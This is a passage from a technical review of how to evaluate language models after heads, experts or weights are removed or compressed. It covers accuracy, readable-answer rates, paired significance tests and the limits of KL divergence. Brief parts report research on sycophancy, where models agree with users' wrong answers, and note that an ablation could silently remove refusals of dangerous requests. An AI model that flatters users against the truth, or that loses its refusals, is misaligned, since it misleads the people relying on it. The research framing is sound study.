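The number of heads removed also affects whether accuracy can distinguish between rankings of heads. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed heads from four small models and tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Accuracy stayed near its normal level at first and then fell sharply. All rankings give similarly high accuracy before the drop and similarly low accuracy after it, so Mishra compared them at the point where each model's accuracy halved, after 12–15% of its heads were removed.

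### Lost answers and lost ability

Scoring software has to find the answer in the model's text, often by looking for a set phrase. A model that works out the right number but never states it in the expected form gets no credit. Accuracy is therefore a product of two things:

$$\text{accuracy}=P(\text{readable answer})\times P(\text{right}\mid\text{readable})$$

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) zeroed heads that they had linked to step-by-step reasoning in a small Qwen model. Accuracy on 32 word problems fell from 65.6% to 0%. Removing random heads instead lowered it to 37.5%. Some failed responses never reached the phrase "The answer is". Others mixed in details from the worked example in the prompt or garbled the numbers. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads support several overlapping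 functions, including reasoning.

Reporting the share of readable answers alongside accuracy helps separate worse reasoning from broken output. When Mishra pruned heads by a poor ranking, only 56–64% of responses had a readable answer, compared with more than 97% under a better ranking. Accuracy under the poor ranking was close to zero, so most of the readable answers must have been wrong, and formatting can't explain the whole loss. In another test, removing a single head cut a model's GSM8K score from 60.4% to 2.6%. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, partly because the test didn't distinguish worse reasoning from broken output.

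Length limits raise the same problem. The tests of receiver heads in *Thought Anchors* counted a response as wrong if it gave no final answer within 16,384 tokens. Excluding those responses hardly changed the comparison. Accuracy was 29% without 512 receiver heads and 39% without the control heads, compared with 28% and 37% when unfinished responses counted as wrong. But excluding them can also mislead, because it hides any damage that stops the model from finishing. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes such breakdowns after the removal of retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a text. The models ignored format instructions and lost track of their own reasoning.

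### How large a drop chance can produce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all the questions that someone might have asked. If a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/200}=0.032$, or 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%. If the intact and ablated models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 4.6 points, and a drop would have to be at least about 9 points to distinguish it from chance.

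In practice both models answer the same questions and find mostly the same ones hard, so the experimenter can compare them question by question. Only the questions where the result changes affect the difference. If the ablation breaks $b$ right answers and fixes $c$ wrong ones, the drop is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here are two ways in which accuracy on 200 questions could fall from 70% to 65%:

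| Broken | Fixed | Paired standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 2.1 points | 0.03 |
| 40 | 30 | 4.2 points | 0.28 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would split the changed answers at least this unevenly. The first ablation probably did harm. The second changed far more answers, but it fixed nearly as many as it broke. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, reports the broken and fixed counts with this test and marks unscorable answers wrong.

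The usual methods for estimating error fail when accuracy is 0% or 100%. Huang's interval for the arithmetic task runs from 0.0% to 0.0%, because resampling 200 wrong answers always gives 200 wrong answers. With no right answers out of $n$, the true accuracy could still be as high as roughly $3/n$, which is 1.5% for Huang's 200 arithmetic problems and about 9% for the 32 word problems of Dura and colleagues.

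Questions that share a passage of text carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large on one reading benchmark that Miller checked.

Sampling answers adds another source of error, because a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the smallest significant difference between two typical models on 164 programming problems. That difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2–4 points if the experimenter also averages many attempts at each problem. An ablated model resembles its original more closely than two separate models resemble each other, so pairing may help even more in an ablation test.

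### Separating specific from general damage

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues looked for heads specific to maths, programming, swearing and rhyming, and measured how much removing them hurt other tasks as well. To find the maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B, they removed 100 small sets of heads, one set at a time, and recorded accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions for each. They then used a regression to estimate how much each head had contributed to the drops in accuracy. Finally, they removed the five heads with the largest estimated effects and ran the full benchmarks. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

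| | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact score | 78.5% | 85.3% | 71.7% |
| Five maths heads set to zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five maths heads set to their mean | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads removed | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

The drops are in points, so the GSM8K drop is about half of the model's original score. The general score averages four benchmarks on common sense, reading, science and academic subjects, and removing random heads lowered it as much as removing the maths heads did. Removing random heads also lowered the GSM8K score, by 6.0 points with a standard deviation of 5.8.

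The four general benchmarks are multiple choice, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution. The arithmetic result, which comes from short sums, makes it unlikely that the five heads matter for long writing in general. Bair and colleagues also point out that earlier work had found two of the heads attending to the two numbers in a sum. Removing only those two heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 35 points.

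Other heads also looked specific until they were tested on the wider set of tasks. Removing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B cut GSM8K accuracy to about 1%, so someone testing only on that benchmark might have called it the model's most important maths head. But the average score on the four general benchmarks also fell by 37.9 points, to near the 31% or so expected from guessing. On many maths questions, the model repeated one sentence.

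A head can also affect how well a model handles a question's format. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one head lowered accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, from 60.4% to 23.7%, just below the level of guessing. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, which asks multiple-choice science questions, rose slightly, which suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge. Evaluation software usually scores the letter of the answer on MMLU and the text of the answer on ARC Challenge, so the head may help the model link answers to letters.

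Some of the results for other models are harder to interpret. Removing five programming heads from Qwen2.5-14B lowered its score on a programming benchmark from 36.0% to 0.0% in all three repetitions. The standard deviation was zero because the score had reached its floor, so it is not evidence of a precise measurement. On GSM8K, the intact model scored only 45.8%, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.6%. The scoring probably missed many of the larger model's right answers. If so, part of its 23-point drop after the removal of maths heads could be due to a change in formatting.

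### The measure can change which heads look important

Olsson and colleagues credited induction heads with in-context learning, which they measured by comparing a model's loss early and late in a text. Many researchers use the same term for learning a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measures both kinds of in-context learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

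They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which appear to carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. To score a head, they took its average output on normal prompts for a task, inserted it into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much this raised the model's output for the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of up to a fifth of the heads with each head's mean output. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt, and Olsson and colleagues' difference in loss on 10,000 texts. Heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other, so when Yin and Steinhardt ablated one kind, they left the top 2% of the other intact.

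Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered it about as much as removing random heads. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. An experimenter who used only one measure would therefore have picked the wrong heads for the other.

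Sparing the other kind of head also affected the result. When function-vector heads were not spared, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did, apparently because some induction heads also worked as function-vector heads.

The accuracy test somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures their effect on correct answers in prompts with solved examples. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by computing the scores on different tasks from those used for testing, though a few of the tasks were variations of each other.

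### Graded measures of the right answer

A graded measure also uses the answer key, but records how strongly the model favours the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an ablation lowers the right one's lead in logits by 1 on each of three questions:

| Lead in logits | Accuracy | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | stays right | −0.03 | −0.03 |
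| 0.5 to −0.5 | becomes wrong | −0.24 | −0.50 |
| −4 to −5 | stays wrong | −0.01 | −0.99 |

Only the second change affects accuracy. Log-probability changes a lot when the model is wrong but hardly at all when it is nearly certain of the right answer. The logit difference changes by 1 every time, but when there are more than two possible answers, it leaves out every token except the two the experimenter chose.

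In Huang's experiments, log-probability could still rise or fall on both tasks. The right answer's log-probability averaged −7.44 nats in arithmetic, a typical probability of about 0.06%, and −0.83 nats in copying, a typical probability of 44%. The copying result shows that a model can be right almost every time while typically giving the right answer a probability below one half.

Mishra found a case where the log-probability of the final answer was already close to its maximum. If a model has written out its reasoning, the answer usually appears there, so the model only has to repeat it. The loss on the answer was below 0.004 nats in all four models. In two of them, a ranking based on this loss assigned at least 96% of the total importance to one head. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, pruning by the answer loss left accuracy 28 and 32 points lower than pruning by the loss on the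 reasoning.

A fall in log-probability can also come mainly from questions the model already got wrong, as in the last row of the table, so log-probability doesn't replace accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both accuracy after head ablation and the change in the difference between the probabilities of "true" and "false".

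### When a rate is near its limit

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) measured how often models agree with a user who states a wrong answer. In each model, Pandey identified heads that respond strongly both to a user's error and to a false statement on its own. Zeroing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the agreement rate from 28% to 81%.

In three larger models, replacing the heads' outputs with their means had little or no effect. Pandey also tried removing the residual stream direction that separates prompts where the user's belief is wrong from prompts where it is right. In a third test, Pandey patched in the heads' activity from prompts where the user was right and measured the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing.

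| Model | Normal agreement | Heads set to mean | Direction removed | Patching, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, 57 heads | 39% | +3.5 points | +10.5 points | −0.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 51 heads | 3.5% | +3 points | +27 points | +3.73 |
| Qwen3-8B, 25 heads | 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |

A floor or ceiling effect can't explain the result for the 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, because a rate of 39% can rise or fall. Pandey attributes the result to redundancy. But the 95% interval for the change runs from −10 to +17 points, so the heads could have as large an effect as the direction without the test detecting it.

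Pandey attributes the Llama-3.3-70B result to its low normal rate, but that rate had plenty of room to rise, and removing the direction did raise it. A better explanation may be that a model agreeing only 3.5% of the time disagrees by a wide margin on most questions, so a modest change in logits reverses few answers.

Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong answer, so its agreement rate couldn't rise, and a small push toward disagreement wouldn't lower it. Patching still changed the model's logit difference, and setting the same heads to zero lowered agreement by 61 points. But both interventions differ from mean replacement. Measuring the logit difference during mean replacement would show whether it had an effect too small to change any answers.

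## Where KL divergence and task behaviour come apart

KL divergence is an appealing way to predict accuracy because measuring it takes one teacher-forced run on any text, whereas measuring accuracy takes an answer key and often thousands of written responses. *G²PTQ* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a way of compressing models that lowers KL divergence, "ultimately leading to enhanced downstream task accuracy". Most of the evidence on whether KL divergence predicts accuracy comes from compressed models, and few studies have tested this by removing heads or experts.

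### Evidence that KL divergence tracks damage

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, used six schemes to store the weights of several chat models in fewer bits, then ran the models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 2% at most, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. KL divergence rose with the share of flipped answers, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU. When they dropped the last layers of Llama-2-13B, the share of flipped answers grew almost in proportion to the number of layers dropped, even while accuracy stayed level.

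Dutta and colleagues attribute the large number of wrong answers that become right to the smaller margins by which the model chose them. In Llama-2-70B, the chosen MMLU option led the next one by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right, but only 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

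Suppose a model with those rates starts with 60% of its answers right. It loses 3.0 points of accuracy when some of its right answers change to wrong ones. Wrong answers that change to a different option make up another 5.3% of all answers, and if a third of these become right, the model gains 1.8 points. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of answers have switched between right and wrong.

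These conditions favoured KL divergence, because Dutta and colleagues computed it on the benchmark's own answer options and compared it with the number of changed answers rather than with accuracy.

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, did compare it with accuracy. They added noise of increasing strength to the weights of six models, scaled to the spread of each weight matrix, and tested reasoning, knowledge, maths, code and the retrieval of facts from long texts. All six models kept their normal accuracy while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. As it rose further, accuracy at first fell roughly in a straight line:

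$$\frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}\approx 1-\alpha\cdot\text{KL}$$

The slope $\alpha$ has to be measured for each model. With stronger disturbances, the relation was no longer linear and differed between tasks, with performance falling more on maths and code than on retrieval.

Other measurements by Helcig and colleagues show how rough the line is. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B had a KL divergence of 0.017 nats and kept 97.9% of its score, which gives a slope of 1.2. The 3-bit version had a divergence of 0.051 nats, for which the line predicts 93.9%, but it kept 96.0%. They advise against fitting the line to 3-bit versions. In Llama-3.3-70B, a version at 0.024 nats kept 99.9% of its score and another at 0.015 nats kept 99.5%. The line predicts the opposite order, but the difference is smaller than the roughly 1% by which an unaltered model's scores vary between runs.

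### Sixty-nine compressed versions of two models

People running a model on their own computer can often choose from hundreds of compressed versions, and many use KL divergence to decide. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues tested whether it helps them choose in *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026). They took 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model without experts. They measured each version's KL divergence from the original on Wikipedia text and averaged its scores on benchmarks of programming, maths, following instructions and using software tools.

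The table gives the rank correlation between KL divergence and average score, with the number of versions in brackets. If a higher KL divergence always meant a lower average score, the correlation would be −1.

| | Qwen3.6 | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All versions | −0.72 (28) | −0.86 (41) |
| Close to the original | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| Further from the original | −0.80 (11) | −0.94 (25) |

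KL divergence separated the badly damaged versions from the good ones but could not rank the good ones, which were close to the original model (up to 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 nats for Devstral).

This split is partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues chose the limits so that the correlation below them was not statistically significant. They therefore tried a second split that ignored KL divergence and kept every version with at least 99% of the original's score. The correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. This split has a weakness too, because keeping only versions with similar scores weakens any correlation.

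Sampling error is another reason for caution. The 17 close Qwen versions scored between 70.7% and 73.1%, so their ranking could change on a fresh set of questions. The 95% intervals for the two correlations run from −0.53 to +0.54 and from −0.63 to +0.33, so a moderate relation could exist. Nikolić and colleagues make the same point and claim only that they found no reliable signal.

A weak negative relation between divergence and score seems more likely to me than none. Nikolić and colleagues work at ByteShape, which produced some of the versions, including the two close Qwen versions with the highest divergence. One of those two had the best score of all 28. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.28 for the other 15, similar to the Devstral figure. On individual benchmarks, 11 of the 16 correlations among close versions were negative, though only two were significant.

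Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants of the divergence measurement, including the median and the highest percentiles of KL divergence, perplexity, longer passages, and responses to instructions instead of Wikipedia text. Among the close versions, no variant's correlation with the average score exceeded 0.25 in either direction. One variant was the share of positions where both models had the same top-ranked token, so converting KL divergence into changed top tokens doesn't solve the problem either.

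### Volume and direction

An identity from the same paper explains how a measure can track change and still miss the score. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ questions. The altered model gets $\ell$ questions right that the original got wrong, and gets $d$ questions wrong that the original got right. The volume of change is $\text{vol}=\ell+d$, and the direction is the share of changes that are improvements, $f=\ell/\text{vol}$. Then

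$$\text{score change}=\frac{\ell-d}{N}=\frac{\text{vol}\cdot f-\text{vol}\cdot(1-f)}{N}=\frac{\text{vol}\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

With 20 changed answers out of 200, the score can stay level or drop a long way:

| Improvements | Losses | $f$ | Score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.3 | −4 points |
| 2 | 18 | 0.1 | −8 points |

The number of answers that change limits how far the score can move. If only 20 of 200 answers change, the score can't move by more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

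Nikolić and colleagues then correlated KL divergence with each part of the formula, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Correlation of KL with | Qwen, close | Qwen, all | Devstral, close | Devstral, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | +0.94 | +0.97 | +0.55 | +0.92 |
| Direction $f$ | −0.14 | −0.70 | −0.41 | −0.86 |

In every group, KL divergence tracked how many answers changed. It tracked whether they changed for better or worse only when the badly damaged versions were included. The leads that Dutta and colleagues measured suggest why. A weak disturbance mostly changes close decisions, where the model is often wrong and a change can correct it. A strong one also changes confident decisions, most of which were right. In the extreme case, a model that can no longer answer anything has lost all its right answers and gained none, so $f$ is zero.

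KL divergence also measures distance from the original model even where the original does badly. Across all 28 Qwen versions, higher divergence went with a higher MMLU score (correlation +0.39). The prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, but the original model tended to start reasoning, and the scoring software then often missed its answer. Versions further from the original may have started reasoning less often. Nikolić and colleagues left MMLU out of the Qwen average for this reason.

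They also measured KL divergence on responses to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In five compressed Qwen versions, the typical divergence was only 8–22% higher on problems the version failed than on problems it passed.

A further test paired one ByteShape version with each of the five others and considered only the problems that exactly one of the two solved. The version with the lower divergence was the one that solved the problem 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But the ByteShape version had a much higher average divergence than the others, so it probably had the higher divergence on most of these problems too. The percentages may therefore mainly reflect that it solved slightly more of them than the other versions did, rather than how well divergence predicts success on a given problem.

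In ablation, KL divergence is probably a poor way to rank heads by their effect on accuracy. The largest divergence Bell found for a single head in GPT-2 small was 0.005 nats, far below both limits for close versions, although the models and texts differ. But removing a head isn't quite like compressing a model. Compression disturbs every part a little, and there is no particular reason to expect it to change right answers more than wrong ones. A head that carries out a task normally pushes towards the right answer, so removing it could give a low $f$ even when the KL divergence is small.

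### The same divergence with opposite results

Two models with the same KL divergence from the original can differ widely in accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B on grade-school maths problems. Both had a divergence of 0.10 nats from the original and nearly the same share of changed top-ranked tokens. The copy made by magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero, scored 33.3 points lower in accuracy than the original. The copy made by Wanda, a method that also considers how large the inputs to each weight usually are, scored 4.8 points higher than the original.

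Felicio doesn't state how many questions the comparison used, so the 4.8-point gain may be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 38-point gap between the two copies. Both copies have a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, which is above the range where Nikolić and colleagues found no correlation. KL divergence can therefore be a poor guide to a particular pair, even at levels where it works well on average.

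One possible explanation is that the two methods changed different tokens. Replacing a 4 with a 7 can ruin a solution in a way that replacing "so" with "therefore" does not. Helcig and colleagues inspected 15 responses by Qwen3-8B, 6,531 tokens in total, and found that a lightly compressed version disagreed with the original's top token at 1.9% of positions. The differences were synonyms, punctuation and other matters of style, and none introduced a factual error. The same number of changes to the digits of a calculation would have done far more harm.

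### From single tokens to whole answers

A small divergence per token can allow a large change in the final answer, because the divergences add up along the text. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RECAL*, work out what the total guarantees. Let $D$ be the expected sum of the per-token divergences over a response sampled from the intact model, and let $A$ be any set of responses, such as all those that reach the right answer. Then

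$$P_{\text{altered}}(A)\;\ge\;P_{\text{intact}}(A)-\sqrt{D/2}$$

This is Pinsker's inequality applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. The table shows what it allows for a response of 200 tokens.

| Mean KL per token (nats) | Total $D$ (nats) | Largest loss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 32 points |
| 0.005 | 1 | 71 points |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100 points |

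At 0.01 nats per token, the bound allows a probability to fall by 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Replacing $\sqrt{D/2}$ with $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$ gives a tighter bound at this level, but it still allows a fall of 93 points.

To rule out a loss of more than 5 points on 200-token answers, the mean KL divergence would have to be at most 0.000025 nats per token. That is less than a fortieth of the 0.0011 nats that Yang and colleagues measured between two ways of running the same unaltered model in 16-bit precision.

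Task behaviour usually changes much less than the bound allows. Helcig and colleagues found that accuracy stayed normal when the divergence was below 0.01 nats per token, including on maths problems with written solutions. This may be because a model can reach the same answer through many different texts. An ablation that only changes the wording can add a lot to $D$ without affecting the chance of a right answer.

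How much of the total has to come from the answer? For the chance of a right answer to fall from 70% to 60%, $D$ must be at least

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx 0.022\ \text{nats}$$

A total of 2 nats is more than 90 times that amount. It could come entirely from rewording or include a collapse in accuracy, and we can't tell which from the total.

### When the model writes its own answers

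Outside a teacher-forced test, an ablated model has to continue from its own mistakes. He et al. compared Mistral-7B-Instruct's performance on two kinds of benchmark after removing either eight attention modules or eight feed-forward blocks.

| | Intact | 8 attention modules removed | 8 feed-forward blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of 5 tests | 69.3% | 69.8% | 64.3% |
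| Written answers, average of 5 tests | 22.3% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| GSM8K, one of the written tests | 48.4% | 36.2% | 0.0% |

Without the eight attention modules, the model lost about two fifths of its average score on written answers, although its multiple-choice results alone would suggest that the modules were dispensable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed more visibly on a simple word problem. It answered correctly without four attention modules, but without eight it wrote a stream of meaningless digits. With eight feed-forward blocks removed, it repeated the same few words.

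He and colleagues suggest three causes. When a model generates an answer, each token comes from its whole vocabulary rather than a few options. The softmax can turn a modest change in logits into a large change in probabilities. Early errors also become part of the input for later tokens.

Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. NQ-Open, one of the written tests, asks factual questions whose answers are usually only a few words long, yet removing the feed-forward blocks cut the score from 27.9% to 2.0%.

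Which tokens the task score compares probably matters too. Suppose the intact model gives the right letter, B, a probability of 0.9. After an ablation, it gives B 0.3, each of the other three letters less than that, and a meaningless token 0.6. Multiple-choice scoring compares only the four letters, so the answer still counts as correct. If the model wrote its own answer, it would most likely produce the meaningless token. KL divergence reflects this change, since B alone contributes $0.9\log(0.9/0.3)\approx 0.99$ nats. In such a case, the divergence is a better warning of damage than the multiple-choice score.

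An experimenter might try to include the effects of earlier mistakes by measuring KL divergence on text that the ablated model has written, but this can also fail. Jiang and colleagues point out that when a damaged model has started repeating itself, the intact model may also predict more repetition if it reads the same text. The KL divergence between them is then low even though the answer has already failed.

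A model's written answers can also change in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Helcig and colleagues compressed Qwen3-8B to 4.7 bits per weight, and its average score stayed about the same. But on GSM8K, the compressed model wrote 2.2% more reasoning before answering, a small but statistically significant increase (p < 0.00001 over 1,319 problems).

### Behaviour that the prompts never elicit

KL divergence measures an ablation's effect only on the prompts tested. If the router never selects an expert on those prompts, zeroing the expert's output changes nothing and the KL divergence is exactly zero, even though the expert might be essential for Korean or chemistry. Similarly, ablating a head that copies names probably has little effect on text without names.

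Averaging can hide a change in a rare behaviour even when the prompts include it, just as it can hide a single badly affected token. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, and an ablation stops the model from refusing. If all responses are equally long, a divergence of 2 nats per token on the responses to such prompts alone would raise the mean by only 0.002 nats, well below the level at which Helcig and colleagues found any loss of accuracy.

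The bound on whole responses has the same limit. Jiang and colleagues note that it also holds for prompts drawn at random from a collection, but it then covers only the average over that collection. It is not guaranteed to hold for a different collection, or for one kind of prompt within the original one.

Experiments by Jiang and colleagues suggest that a lower KL divergence on a mixed set of prompts can come with worse performance on one kind of task. Their method, RECAL, chooses which channels to delete from a model's feed-forward blocks. It gives more weight to tokens where a trial deletion caused a high KL divergence. They applied it to Qwen3-8B, retrained the model and compared it with one pruned without RECAL and retrained in the same way. They measured KL divergence on 128 responses divided equally between maths, code, science and instruction following.

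| After pruning and retraining | Without RECAL | With RECAL |
|---|---|---|
| KL on the most damaged fifth of tokens | 0.627 | 0.470 |
| Competition maths | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| Programming | 25.9% | 28.3% |
| Science | 42.4% | 40.4% |
| Instruction following | 19.5% | 18.3% |

The drop in instruction following is small, but the score fell in all eight comparisons that Jiang and colleagues made across two models and four pruning methods. Instruction prompts had shown high divergence after pruning, so the method had not overlooked them. (Because RECAL also changes the text used to choose the channels, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lowering KL divergence.)

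### What to report beside KL divergence

KL divergence is still worth reporting. A high value is a good sign that an ablation has disrupted the model, and a low one on the task's own text usually means that few answers have changed. To connect it with behaviour, an experimenter needs several other results:

- **The text behind the number.** This includes the prompts, which model wrote the responses, how long they were and whether the sum covered the full vocabulary. Helcig and colleagues used only the ten most probable tokens, so their limit of 0.01 nats may not carry over to other studies.
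- **Changed top tokens and total variation on the same text.** Felicio recommends these for comparing results across texts and models. They show how much the predictions changed, but not whether the change did harm.
- **Improvements and losses as separate counts.** With both numbers, a reader can calculate the volume, the direction and the change in score, and can test whether the change exceeds chance.
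- **Accuracy on answers that the model writes itself.** The share of readable answers, the average length and the share that reach the length limit belong beside it.
- **Results on other kinds of prompt.** These should include tasks that the component isn't supposed to affect, and any rare behaviour that would matter if it changed.

A control with the same KL divergence would be useful. Suppose that removing five selected heads gives a divergence of 0.02 nats and lowers accuracy by 15 points. The experimenter could remove random heads until the divergence on the same text also reaches about 0.02 nats, and repeat this with many random sets. If accuracy then falls by only 3 points on average, the size of the change in predictions can't explain the damage from the selected heads. If accuracy also falls by about 15 points, the selected heads may have a larger effect on the output than most heads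 but no special role in the task.

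## The synergistic core experiments, judged step by step

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues claim that language models contain a *synergistic core*, a set of components, mostly in the middle layers, that combine information. They damaged this core by removing components in order and, separately, by adding noise. They measured the effects with KL divergence and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, and compared them with the effects of damaging random components in several model families. This design is much stronger than a single removal with a single measure. Most of the objections below come from standards that other ablation studies suggest, and their paper does not discuss them.

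The idea comes from neuroscience. In 2022, Luppi and colleagues reported in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* that redundant interactions dominate the brain regions for sensing and movement, while synergistic ones support complex cognition. Human brains also rely more on synergy than other primates' brains do.

### Redundant and synergistic information

Suppose we toss two fair coins, and the target $Y$ is whether they show different faces. Seeing one coin gives no information about $Y$, but seeing both gives one bit, so that bit is synergistic. If the second coin is instead a copy of the first and $Y$ is the face they show, seeing either coin gives the whole bit, so the information is redundant.

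Partial information decomposition extends this to mixed cases. It starts from mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and splits what two sources say about a target into four parts:

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2)=\text{Red}+\text{Unq}_1+\text{Unq}_2+\text{Syn}$$

$$I(Y;X_1)=\text{Red}+\text{Unq}_1,\qquad I(Y;X_2)=\text{Red}+\text{Unq}_2$$

The unique parts, $\text{Unq}_1$ and $\text{Unq}_2$, each come from only one source. Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so a researcher has to define one part before calculating the others.

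The amount of synergy depends on how it is defined. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) give the example of a target that is 1 only when two independent coins both show heads. Together the coins give 0.811 bits about the target, and each alone gives 0.311. A common rule counts the smaller of the two single-coin amounts as redundant, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. The definition Riedl and Rosas use in this example gives 0.311 bits of synergy.

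It is unclear which rule the synergistic core study used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues print a rule that takes the smaller amount separately for each value of the target, but Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using the common rule. Rosas worked on both papers. Computing the ranking under both rules would show whether the choice of rule affects it.

### From the size of an output to a ranking

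The ranking takes five steps.

1. The model answers 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that range from correcting grammar to writing an empathetic dialogue. Each answer is 100 tokens long.
2. At every token $t$, the researchers record the length of each head's output before the output projection, $a(h,t)=\lVert r_t^h\rVert_2$. For an expert, they record the length of its output vector.
3. For each pair of heads, they decompose the information that the two lengths at one token give about the two lengths at the next.
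4. They average each head's synergy and redundancy over tokens, prompts and partners.
5. They rank the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

The third step uses integrated information decomposition, which extends the method to change over time. It produces 16 terms, of which the study keeps two: synergy that is still synergy at the next token, and redundancy that is still redundancy. Under the common rule, the redundancy term for heads 1 and 2 is

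$$\min_{i,j\in\{1,2\}} I\big(a(h_i,t);\,a(h_j,t+1)\big)$$

The redundancy is the smallest of four quantities that measure how well each head's current length predicts its own next length and the other head's. If the four correlations are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 and the lengths follow a bell curve, the redundancy is $-\tfrac12\log(1-0.4^2)\approx 0.087$ nats.

Two heads therefore count as redundant when their outputs grow and shrink together. They could still add quite different vectors to the residual stream, for instance if both respond strongly at the start of a sentence. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single length can't capture what a head's output contains. Only an intervention can show whether two such heads can replace each other.

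Subtracting ranks has a side effect. Take two of 100 heads, with rank 100 as the highest:

| Head | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 1 | 49 |

Head B ranks as more "synergistic" than head A, although its synergy is only average. The damage from removing top-ranked heads might therefore come from their low redundancy rather than their synergy. Ranking heads for removal by synergy alone, and separately by low redundancy alone, would distinguish the two explanations.

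The measure suits experts less well than heads. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs 6 of its 64 routed experts per token, so a typical expert is active on about nine tokens in 100, and two given experts would both be active on about one token in 100. The paper doesn't specify what value it records when an expert doesn't run. If the value is zero, the expert ranking mostly describes the router's choices.

Riedl and Rosas explain that rankings built from pairs can't detect synergy among three or more components, and that the full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables because the number of terms grows so fast. They also warn that estimates from limited data tend to inflate synergy. They recommend shuffling each time series in blocks and recomputing the scores to see how much synergy appears by chance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't describe such a check, and their series have only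 100 points each.

### Why the middle layers rank highest

When the ranking is averaged by layer in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, the middle layers are the most synergistic and the early and late layers are the most redundant. The experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite show the same pattern.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues relate the arch to a common view of transformers, in which early layers assemble tokens into words and concepts, middle layers do more abstract work, and late layers turn the result back into tokens. They also looked at saved copies of Pythia-1B from different stages of training. The arch was absent from the earliest copies and formed gradually.

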